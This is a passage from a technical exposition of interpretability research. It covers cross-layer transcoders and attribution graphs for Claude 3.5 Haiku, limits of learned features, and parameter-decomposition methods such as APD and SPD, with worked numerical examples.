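Most of the circuits in the earlier cases consist of heads, MLP layers or neurons. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two studies that replace neurons with learned features and trace how the features affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

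Some of the features are active in contexts that look unrelated, such as sums and journal citations. But the features belong to a second network that approximates Haiku, so finding one of them in two contexts is evidence of reuse in Haiku only if Haiku itself computes in a similar way.

### Why neurons are poor units

Many neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Attention heads and whole MLP layers are coarser units than neurons, and each has many unrelated roles.

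For example, two dimensions can represent three concepts if their directions are 120° apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, a measurement along its direction gives 1 and measurements along the other two give −0.5. Treating negative values as zero recovers the right answer. If the first two are both active at strength 1, they interfere with each other, and each measures 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are active at once, and methods for undoing it look for descriptions with few active features.

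Sparse autoencoders split the activations at one point in a network into features. An encoder computes the feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. The features help show what the network represents, but not how it computes later features from earlier ones, because each feature usually involves many neurons and each neuron has its own nonlinearity.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this problem with transcoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so its features can replace the layer's neurons.

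### The cross-layer transcoder

Models often strengthen the same signal in several consecutive layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. A cross-layer transcoder can represent such a chain as one feature, because each feature reads from one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

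Let x_ℓ be the residual stream that the features at layer ℓ read, and y_ℓ the output of that layer's MLP. The feature values a_ℓ and the predicted output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

E_ℓ is the encoder matrix for layer ℓ, and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder matrix from the features of layer k to the output of layer ℓ. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Training minimises

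loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i})

The first term penalises errors in the predicted outputs. In the second term, d_{ℓ,i} is the vector formed by joining all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer ℓ. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so this term roughly counts the active features. The constant c controls how quickly tanh levels off, and λ sets the strength of this second penalty.

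### From replacement model to attribution graph

Substituting ŷ_ℓ for every MLP output gives a replacement model, which keeps the original attention heads. Its errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers construct a more exact version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP layer.
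2. Compute the transcoder's features and predicted outputs from the same run.
3. At each layer and token, add an error node equal to the real MLP output minus the predicted one.
4. Hold the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The local replacement model now gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt. It also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. If source s has activation a_s, its edge to feature t is

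A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

The weight w_{s→t} is the sum over every direct path from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edge is the source's activation times this weight, so an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.4 give an edge of 0.8. The edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold.

The result is an attribution graph whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace them back further.

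The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the model's behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features by looking at text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand into supernodes.

### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph contains parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for "near 36 plus near 60" leading to features for "the sum is near 92". Another works out the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to "the sum ends in 5". The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95.

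Features such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" act like entries in a lookup table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. Before the threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives one contribution from each, so its total input f satisfies

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must exceed it too. A single step therefore cannot produce a feature that responds to every sum equal to 5 and no others.

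Interventions in Haiku mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the size estimate mostly intact, and the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself would have given a last digit of 2. The graph is better at predicting which pathway will change than what the exact answer will be.

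An attribution graph describes only one prompt. To look for connections that hold for every sum, Ameisen and colleagues computed the direct weights between features through the residual stream, because these weights are the same for every prompt. Among features active on two-digit sums, most of these connections made sense. For example, features for numbers ending in 5 receive input from the features for both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8".

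The weights were much harder to interpret without the restriction to sums. Superposition creates large weights between features that are never active together, so most of a feature's strongest connections may have no effect in practice.

### The same feature outside arithmetic

The "6 + 9" feature also activates in text with no written sum. In a table of astronomical observations, it activates where the table should give minute 45 as the end of a measurement that started at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it activates just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995.

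Lindsey and colleagues found that five features from the simple arithmetic graphs also appear in the graph for this citation. Replacing the "6 + 9" features with a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, as expected from the lookup table.

Haiku uses the addition feature in citations without intervention from researchers. This is stronger evidence of reuse than the repair of GPT-2 Medium, where the inhibition heads helped on the second task only when researchers set their attention.

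Features can also take part in a longer calculation. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. Together with features that recognise the multiplication, they also help produce the correct answer, 27. The second operation uses the result of the first, which does not happen in the unions of string or phoneme circuits.

Lindsey and colleagues selected these examples, and they say that their tools biased the selection. They call their case studies existence proofs and do not measure how often citations or tables activate the addition features.

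### Features shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs have similar structures, with shared features for smallness and for opposites, and separate features for the language of the answer. Of 27 features in the groups labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to remain in all three pruned graphs.

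The researchers then replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, and Haiku gave a synonym in the appropriate language each time. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language, and changing the language features changed the language of the answer. These swaps show that the operation, the word and the language are partly separable. However, the synonym features needed about four times their normal activation to change the answer, so the swap does not reproduce the model's normal activity.

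A broader test used paragraphs on many topics and their translations. For each pair of languages, the researchers divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either (IoU). They used unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. The overlap was low in the first and last layers, where features depend on particular words, and higher in the middle layers. Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller 18-layer research model did, especially between English and Chinese.

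English still has a special role. Features for largeness often connect more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their translations.

### How well the replacement matches the original

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average features active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

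The 18-layer model, with all its MLP layers replaced, gave the same top prediction as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure does not apply to Haiku, whose reconstruction error is nearly twice as high, or to the local replacement model, whose error nodes make it match the original on the prompt it was built for.

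Because of the error nodes, checking that the outputs match doesn't test the graphs, so the researchers tested the effects of interventions instead. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. This is good evidence that the graphs identify important influences, although some of the agreement is nearly automatic because direct effects are linear in both the graph and the model when attention stays fixed. Indirect effects and effects on the final answer are better tests.

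Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, and compared the results. One layer later, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew in later layers. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct outputs better, did slightly worse on this test.

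The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

### Cross-layer transcoders for open models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues published a replication of the method in 2025 with researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode. In March 2026, *CLT-Forge* provided an open library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale.

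In the largest recent test, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (*Cross-Layer TopK*, 2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and released its weights in November. It has 32,768 features in each of 36 layers, about 1.2 million in all. Because each layer's features write to their own layer and every later one, it needs 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 decoder matrices, compared with 36 for separate transcoders.

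The method keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across the whole model, and training determines how to divide them among the layers. Middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, mostly receive 12 to 14 features, while the last layer receives 0.9 on average. The method left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features per token. In that version, 41% of the features had stopped activating.

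Zhuo and colleagues also measured how much of each attribution graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, averaged over the important nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that runs from the prompt through features alone. Over 100 prompts, the completeness score averaged 0.902 and the replacement score averaged 0.617. The replacement score is lower because error nodes can contribute at every step. If 90% of the input at each of four steps comes from non-error nodes, only 0.9⁴ = 66% of the influence avoids error nodes.

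Adding features would reduce these errors slowly. The unexplained variance fell in proportion to m^(−0.16), where m is the number of features per layer, so halving it would take about 76 times as many features if that trend continued. The two graph scores also don't show whether Qwen3-8B computes its answers the same way. The JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features.

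### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, and features became less general as the transcoder grew. A related problem is absorption, where narrow features take over part of a general one and leave gaps in it. For example, a feature might respond to US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

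Reuse is hard to count because two prompts may activate different features that do the same job, so Lindsey and colleagues regard the sharing they find as a lower bound. Grouping features into supernodes partly solves the problem, but the groups depend on the researcher's judgement. Lindsey and colleagues point out that they choose the groups before seeing the results of interventions, so a group chosen to fit a preferred explanation could still fail the test. Dictionaries with several levels of generality might avoid some of the manual grouping.

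### Attention remains unexplained

The graphs show what information attention heads carry between tokens, but not why the heads attend where they do. In "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", an induction head attends to the earlier "Sally" because that token follows "Aunt". Haiku's graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" leads to "Sally" in the answer.

The same problem arises with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the option labelled B but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph of this kind would probably also miss the central step of the IOI circuit, in which inhibition heads change where the mover heads attend.

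Ameisen and colleagues accept that this makes some graphs essentially useless. They chose case studies where attention was not the main part of the computation, and they suggest training dictionaries for attention layers too.

### Would another dictionary give the same features?

Transcoders trained from different random starting points often learn different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many of the features that recur closely match single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its read and write directions both match those of one neuron. In Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up 58–83% of feature activations in late layers.

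They then trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and about half of those were neuron features. The neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the transcoder's agreement with the real layer on how the output responds to small changes in the input.

Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder made better replacements than neurons with weak activations removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski got better results from neurons by keeping only the strongest ones for each token and adding a trained linear correction. Their model predicted the original's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of the neuron features for addition lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, so at least some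 arithmetic features correspond to parts the network already has.

But transcoders can isolate patterns that single neurons do not. For common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while for neurons this almost never happened. Some kinds of transcoder also learn many recurring features that do not match a neuron. Most of the evidence concerns transcoders for single layers, so it does not show that Haiku's features are mostly neurons.

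### Shortcuts that skip a step

A cross-layer transcoder can predict every layer's output correctly while computing it differently from the model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this in a small network built to compute a Boolean function in two steps, where the second layer uses the first layer's results. The transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and produced the final answer directly.

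The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. Joining the four vectors gives one vector of length √4 = 2, so the penalty is at most twice that for writing to one layer. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would incur four times the one-layer penalty.

Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders can explain the same behaviour in a language model differently. When Gemma-2-2B predicted the word "sell" in a memorised software licence, per-layer transcoders revealed a general feature for lists of verbs, and changing it altered the form of the verb that the model predicted. The cross-layer graph instead linked early token features almost directly to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation. This is only suggestive evidence that the cross-layer graph is wrong, because nobody knows the full mechanism in Gemma.

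Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee the same mechanism. They train on varied data, require the transcoder to match every layer and not just the final output, and check the results with interventions. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates Texas features before answering "Austin". Replacing those features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so there is a shortcut alongside the two-step route. Interventions like this can confirm a step in the graph but are less useful for finding one the graph omits.

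### Text unlike the training data

Learned features also depend on the data used to train them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace why Haiku refused. This is a serious gap because unusual prompts are often the ones researchers most want to explain.

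Unusual text can also activate too many features. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typos to prompts for GPT-2 and counted how many different sparse-autoencoder features were active in layer 6. With a typo in every word, the count was nearly 30% higher than for clean text.

In a toy example in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data paired concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even when training supplied the correct concept values. Sparse coding, which searches for the best feature values separately for each input, recovered all three concepts. The test is small, but it suggests that an encoder can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts, which reusable features should handle.

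In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) study another cause of failure. New data can change which directions in activation space the model mainly uses. If a dictionary covers one direction and the activations rotate 30° away from it, the dictionary can represent only cos² 30° = 75% of their squared length.

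Their repair estimates the new directions from unlabelled activations, rotates the decoder towards them and then adjusts it to reduce the remaining error. It needs no gradient-based retraining. In tests on several language models, it identified features that affect the output as well as or better than retraining on the new data did.

The repair leaves the encoder unchanged, so the same features are active before and after it. A feature that responds wrongly to a typo will therefore still do so. Lim and colleagues also caution that rotating the decoder can change what a feature means and how it affects the model's output, so researchers would need to recheck their old labels before using them on the new data.

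## Recovering known mechanisms from the weights of toy networks

Many of the doubts about Haiku's features arise because the features belong to a second network. Splitting the original network's weights avoids this problem, since all the pieces together reproduce the network's output without error nodes. The method also works on any weight matrix, including those in attention layers.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, January 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ. A parameter component is another vector of the same length. A component for one mechanism should do more than a vector of zeros, which does nothing, but less than θ, which does everything the network does. For example, the weights that store the fact that the sky is blue may involve many neurons in several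 layers, but together they still form one vector. Removing that vector should leave the output unchanged on any input that does not need the fact.

Most of the infinitely many ways to split θ are useless, so researchers have tested these methods mainly on toy networks whose mechanisms they can work out in advance.

### Three demands and their cost in bits

Braun and colleagues want the components to meet three demands:

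1. **Faithfulness:** the components add up to θ. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
2. **Minimality:** the network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
3. **Simplicity:** each component has as low a rank as possible, added up over all the matrices it involves.

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can vary in. A rank-one matrix responds to only one direction in its input and produces output along only one direction. Without the third requirement, θ itself would be a perfect solution, because one component would be enough for every input.

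The second and third demands come from the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that takes the fewest bits to write down. Here the data are the network's computations on each input. If there are C components and recording a strength takes α bits, then describing the computation on input x takes

length(x) = Σ over active components c of (log₂ C + α · rank(c))

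The first term is the number of bits needed to identify an active component, and the second is the number needed to specify a strength for each of its ranks. With 1,024 components and α = 8, two active rank-one components take 2 × (10 + 8) = 36 bits, while a single rank-two component that combines them takes 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits. But the merged component still takes 26 bits when the network needs only half of it, compared with 18 bits for one rank-one component. Merging therefore saves bits if the network needs both halves on more than 8/18 ≈ 44% of the inputs where it needs either, so the principle groups only pieces that are often needed together.

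### Attribution and top-k selection

An optimiser cannot minimise this length directly, because the rank and the number of active components are whole numbers. APD uses approximations instead. It starts with random components and repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on an input x and estimate the importance of each component P_c from the gradients of the outputs f_o:

   A_c(x) = √(average over outputs o of (∇f_o(x) · P_c)²)

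   As in attribution patching, this is a straight-line estimate of how much the output would change without the component.
2. Add up the k components with the highest estimates, and run the network again with only this sum as its weights. In practice, k is an average over a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more components than others.
3. Adjust the components to reduce

   loss = ‖θ − Σ_c P_c‖² + β · (difference between the two outputs) + α · Σ |λ|^p

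The last term applies to the selected components. The singular values λ measure how strongly each of a component's matrices acts along each of its directions. Penalising them with p at or below 1 pushes the weaker ones towards zero, which lowers the rank.

A decomposition can add up to θ and use few components but still be meaningless. Suppose the network is a single weight of 1, and a method splits it into 1, 1 and −1. The sum is right and the first component alone gives the right output, but the other two correspond to nothing in the network. Braun and colleagues describe a general version of this problem, in which one component cancels out a set of invented ones. They therefore require that the inactive components can be partly or wholly removed, in any combination, without changing the output. Checking every combination is impossible, so APD relies on its gradient estimates instead.

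### Random masks in place of estimates

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, published a successor in June 2025 that tests such combinations by sampling them. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

For an input vector a to the matrix W, subcomponent c measures how much of a lies along its reading direction v_c and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of W.

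Each subcomponent has a causal importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1, which says how far the network needs it on input x. A very small network γ_c learns to predict this number from the amount that the subcomponent reads:

g_c(x) = clip(γ_c(v_c · a))

The clip function turns values below 0 into 0 and values above 1 into 1. On each training step, SPD draws a random number r_c between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent and computes a mask:

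m_c = g_c(x) + (1 − g_c(x)) · r_c

The masked matrix is W′ = Σ_c m_c u_c v_cᵀ. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays fully on. One with importance 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1, and the output should be the same regardless. The full loss is

loss = (error in the sum) + β₁ · (output error with all matrices masked) + β₂ · (average output error with one matrix masked) + β₃ · Σ_c g_c(x)^p

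The last term lowers every importance as far as the output errors allow.

### A matrix with two pieces

Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). One way to split it is:

- Piece 1 reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 1).
- Piece 2 reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 3).

The input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 1). Piece 2 reads 0 from this input, so it contributes nothing regardless of its mask, and its importance can be 0. If the importance of piece 1 were 0.6, a random number of 0.5 would give a mask of 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and an output of (1.6, 0.8) instead of (2, 1). Training would reduce this error by raising the importance towards 1.

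Another split of the same matrix uses a piece that reads (1, 1) and writes (2, 1), and a piece that reads (0, 1) and writes (−1, 2). On the input (0, 1), both pieces are needed to produce the correct output (1, 3). If the second piece had importance 0, a mask of 0.5 would give (1.5, 2), so its importance must be 1. Over the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the importances add up to 3 for this split and 2 for the first split, so SPD favours the first split.

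Random masks also expose the false split of 1 into 1, 1 and −1. If the last two pieces have importance 0 and receive masks of 0.9 and 0.2, the total weight is 1 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.7, and the output is wrong.

### What the new method repairs

APD uses a lot of memory because every component is as large as the whole network. SPD stores a rank-one piece of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix as 2,000 numbers instead of a million.

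APD is also very sensitive to k, which researchers have to choose before they know how many mechanisms each input needs. SPD learns this number for each input. Researchers still have to choose β₃, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe this setting as much more forgiving. Training is also more stable in SPD because almost every subcomponent is at least partly on and receives a gradient. In APD, a component outside the top k receives no gradient, which makes a wrong selection harder to correct.

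Using actual ablation instead of gradient estimates also avoids the errors that near-zero gradients can cause in attribution patching, for example when an attention head already attends almost entirely to one token.

APD's components tend to be too small because its simplicity penalty falls whenever a component shrinks, which conflicts with the requirement that the components sum to the original weights. SPD's subcomponents have rank one from the start, so it doesn't need this penalty and penalises their importance instead of their size.

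The disadvantage is that each subcomponent belongs to only one matrix. To describe a mechanism that has a rank above one or spans several layers, researchers must group subcomponents that are active together. In the toy tests, they already knew which subcomponents belonged together.

### Recovering inputs in superposition

The simplest test network compresses its inputs and then reconstructs them:

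output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

One version of the toy network compresses 5 inputs into 2 dimensions, and another compresses 40 into 10. Each input is nonzero only 5% of the time. When just one input is active, the network uses only that input's column of W, and ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, removes most of the interference with the other outputs. The correct decomposition therefore has one component per column. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition cannot find five components in the smaller network because its matrix has rank 2.

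The table compares the recovered columns with the real ones. Each cell gives the cosine similarity of their directions and then the ratio of their lengths, both of which should be 1.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions, extra identity matrix | not recovered | 1.000, 0.992 |
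| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions, extra identity matrix | not recovered | 1.000, 1.031 |

APD's components pointed in the right directions but were 6–11% too short. The method was also brittle on the smallest network, where it worked only after the researchers changed how they computed the attributions.

The identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, tests for feature splitting because a transcoder could imitate it with ever narrower features. SPD represented the 2 × 2 identity with two subcomponents that are active on nearly every input, and left the spare ones close to zero. Requiring the components to add up to the original weights does not rule out splitting, contrary to what Braun and colleagues had argued, because extra pieces can cancel out. Random masks penalise such cancellation.

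### More functions than neurons

Another network is trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. It learns to use several neurons for each function, which works better than computing half the functions perfectly and ignoring the rest. Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation.

APD found components for all 100 functions, and each component used roughly the same neurons as the original network used for that function. To test the components, the researchers removed half of them at random. The output barely changed if the components for the active inputs remained, but changed a lot otherwise. Some components also contained part of a second function. One input is active at a time on average, so k = 1 is the natural choice, but it produced more components that represented two functions than k = 1.28 did. With k = 1.28, the method also spread some functions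 over several components.

The two methods disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream. APD divided it into about 100 pieces, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that are active together, which amounts to one rank-50 component that every function uses. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right, and it does match the original network's use of its neurons more closely. They attribute APD's answer to a poor choice of k. But they did not know the correct answer in advance, so for this matrix the test compares the two methods without checking either against a known mechanism.

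The decomposition SPD finds also depends on β₃. If β₃ is too low, several subcomponents of the input matrix become important for the same function. If it is too high, the output matrix splits into roughly one piece per function, much as in APD, but the importances fall far below 1 and the output errors rise. Researchers could use these errors to detect a bad setting even when they don't know the true mechanisms.

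Spreading the neurons over several layers makes the task harder. With two layers of 25 neurons, more of APD's components represented two functions, and APD performed poorly on deeper networks. SPD recovered all the functions in the two-layer network and 102 functions in a network with three layers of 17 neurons, but its results for these networks varied with the random seed. In the two-layer network, the recovered pieces made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, for reasons that Bushnaq and colleagues do not understand.

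*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) questions what the one-layer network is doing. The network's random connections to the residual stream mix the inputs slightly, which adds an unintended mixing task to the 100 functions. Its advantage over a network that computes only 50 functions grows with the amount of mixing and disappears without it. This does not change how well the subcomponents match the network's weights, but it makes the test weak evidence that SPD could separate many nonlinear functions that share neurons in a real model.

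### Dividing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, took a different approach in April 2025. They measure the difference D between the network's output on one input and its output on another, chosen at random. The gradient ∇D says how a small change in each weight would change this difference. The method learns a set of directions in weight space from which a few are enough to rebuild each gradient:

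∇D ≈ V_out · top-k(V_in · ∇D)

V_in measures how much of each direction the gradient contains, top-k keeps the largest amounts, and V_out turns them back into a gradient.

On the network with five inputs and two dimensions, the method found the five expected directions, with a reconstruction error of 19%. A second network had to compute weighted sums of ten inputs, so several mechanisms shared the same weights. The error was 6.4%, and the researchers could read the network's sums from the directions fairly accurately (r² = 0.92). They also trained a network to square each of five inputs. The method again found one direction per input, but the error was 32%, partly because the method's settings allowed less than one direction per example on average.

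Moving the weights along one of these directions mostly changed only the relevant outputs. But the directions do not have to add up to the original weights, so the method does not specify how far to move the weights to remove a mechanism. It also does not clearly reveal a mechanism's rank. In a network where groups of five inputs were always on or off together, the expected mechanisms had rank five, but rank-one directions reconstructed the gradients almost as well.

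Chrisman and colleagues also found 100 directions in one attention layer of a small language model trained on children's stories. One mattered most at the word "Thank" when the next word was "you". Another was important after phrases such as "Lily and", where a name should follow. Most directions seemed interpretable, but the reconstruction error was 40%. In a layer of an image model, the error was 23%, but many of the directions were harder to interpret and 40% were never active.

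### Small transformers

In November 2025, Christensen and Smith applied SPD to transformers (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*). They first had to change how SPD predicts causal importance. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but a matrix may receive nearly the same vector for both. The original prediction function takes one position at a time as input, so it would then give them nearly the same importance. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the function could use the surrounding tokens.

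They tested this on a toy transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no MLP layers. It receives 64 tokens, in which a special token appears once at a random place and again at the end. It must output the token that followed the first appearance. This requires an induction head in the second layer, which relies on an earlier head that passes information about a token to the next one, as in the IOI circuit.

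SPD recovered this circuit with 16 subcomponents. Five of the six attention matrices needed only one each. The sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, used 11 in total and about five on each input. Christensen and Smith think it needs more than one because it has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

The subcomponents reproduced the model's output almost perfectly, but its attention patterns less well. The average KL divergence from the original patterns was 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first. The training loss depended only on the final prediction, so some of the first-layer differences may be at positions that have no effect on that prediction.

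Next, Christensen and Smith decomposed GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, most of the weights are unused, and training can use them to build a shortcut, such as new pieces in the last layer that simply output "golf". To discourage this, they masked only a random subset of layers at a time and left the others with their original weights, so that a shortcut could not rely on the rest of the decomposed network being present.

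The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first MLP layer, two were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing their directions in the original model made it much less likely to name the right sport but hardly affected unrelated examples. Christensen and Smith suggest they may have found where GPT-2 stores the two facts.

This reading is plausible, but a direction that identifies Tiger Woods in general, rather than specifically as a golfer, could pass the same tests. Prompting the edited model for Woods's nationality would help distinguish the two. The researchers also found that the edited model still outputs "Tiger Woods" when prompted for the most famous golfer, and took this as a sign that the model stores the fact in one direction only. But that prompt does not contain "Woods", so the suppressed piece would probably have been inactive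 even without the edit.

### What the toy tests leave open

In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Filan asked Sharkey, who helped develop APD and SPD, how the researchers chose k. They searched for values that gave the known mechanisms, which is impossible for a network nobody understands. This weakens the evidence for APD considerably. SPD removes k, which answers part of the objection, but researchers still have to set β₃. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking that SPD recovers it as one component, which would test SPD against a known mechanism in a network that researchers don't otherwise understand.

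Filan also asked how APD would handle parts that are always active together. A car's speedometer and steering wheel are both in use whenever someone drives, so APD might treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that the right division depends on which function one wants to explain, and agreed that the data must include cases that distinguish the parts. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) illustrates the same problem. If its two inputs were always equal, the best split would have one piece that acts on their sum and another that acts on their difference. The second piece would never be needed because the difference would always be zero, and neither piece would match those that are best when the inputs occur separately.

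A related difficulty arises when two subcomponents can each produce the answer alone, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Random masks will sometimes weaken both, so at least one must have a high importance. The penalty is lower if only one does, and the choice between them may be arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can count a subcomponent as causally important even if the network could compensate for its loss.

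Random masks also test only a sample of the possible combinations, so they may miss the most damaging ones. Later work uses adversarial masks to search for these.

The larger uncertainty is whether mechanisms in real models add together in weight space as they do in these toy networks. Braun and colleagues treat this as an assumption to test, and note that theoretical constructions for computing many functions in superposition do combine mechanisms this way, at least approximately. But the largest network in the SPD tests had 51 neurons and about 100,000 decomposed weights, and usually only one or two of its inputs were active at once. A language model has to use many kinds of information on every token, so a much smaller share of its mechanisms may be inactive at any one time.

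## A whole language model's weights divided into 10,000 pieces

The work on toy networks left open whether a real language model's weights divide in the same way. In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published the first decomposition of a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) introduces adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applies it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which the researchers trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. VPD decomposes all 24 weight matrices in the layers, which hold about 28 million of the parameters. The researchers did not decompose the remaining parameters, which convert tokens to vectors and back.

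### Masks chosen to do damage

VPD builds on stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues tested on toy networks. SPD randomly scales the subcomponents it predicts are causally unimportant on a token and checks that the output stays the same.

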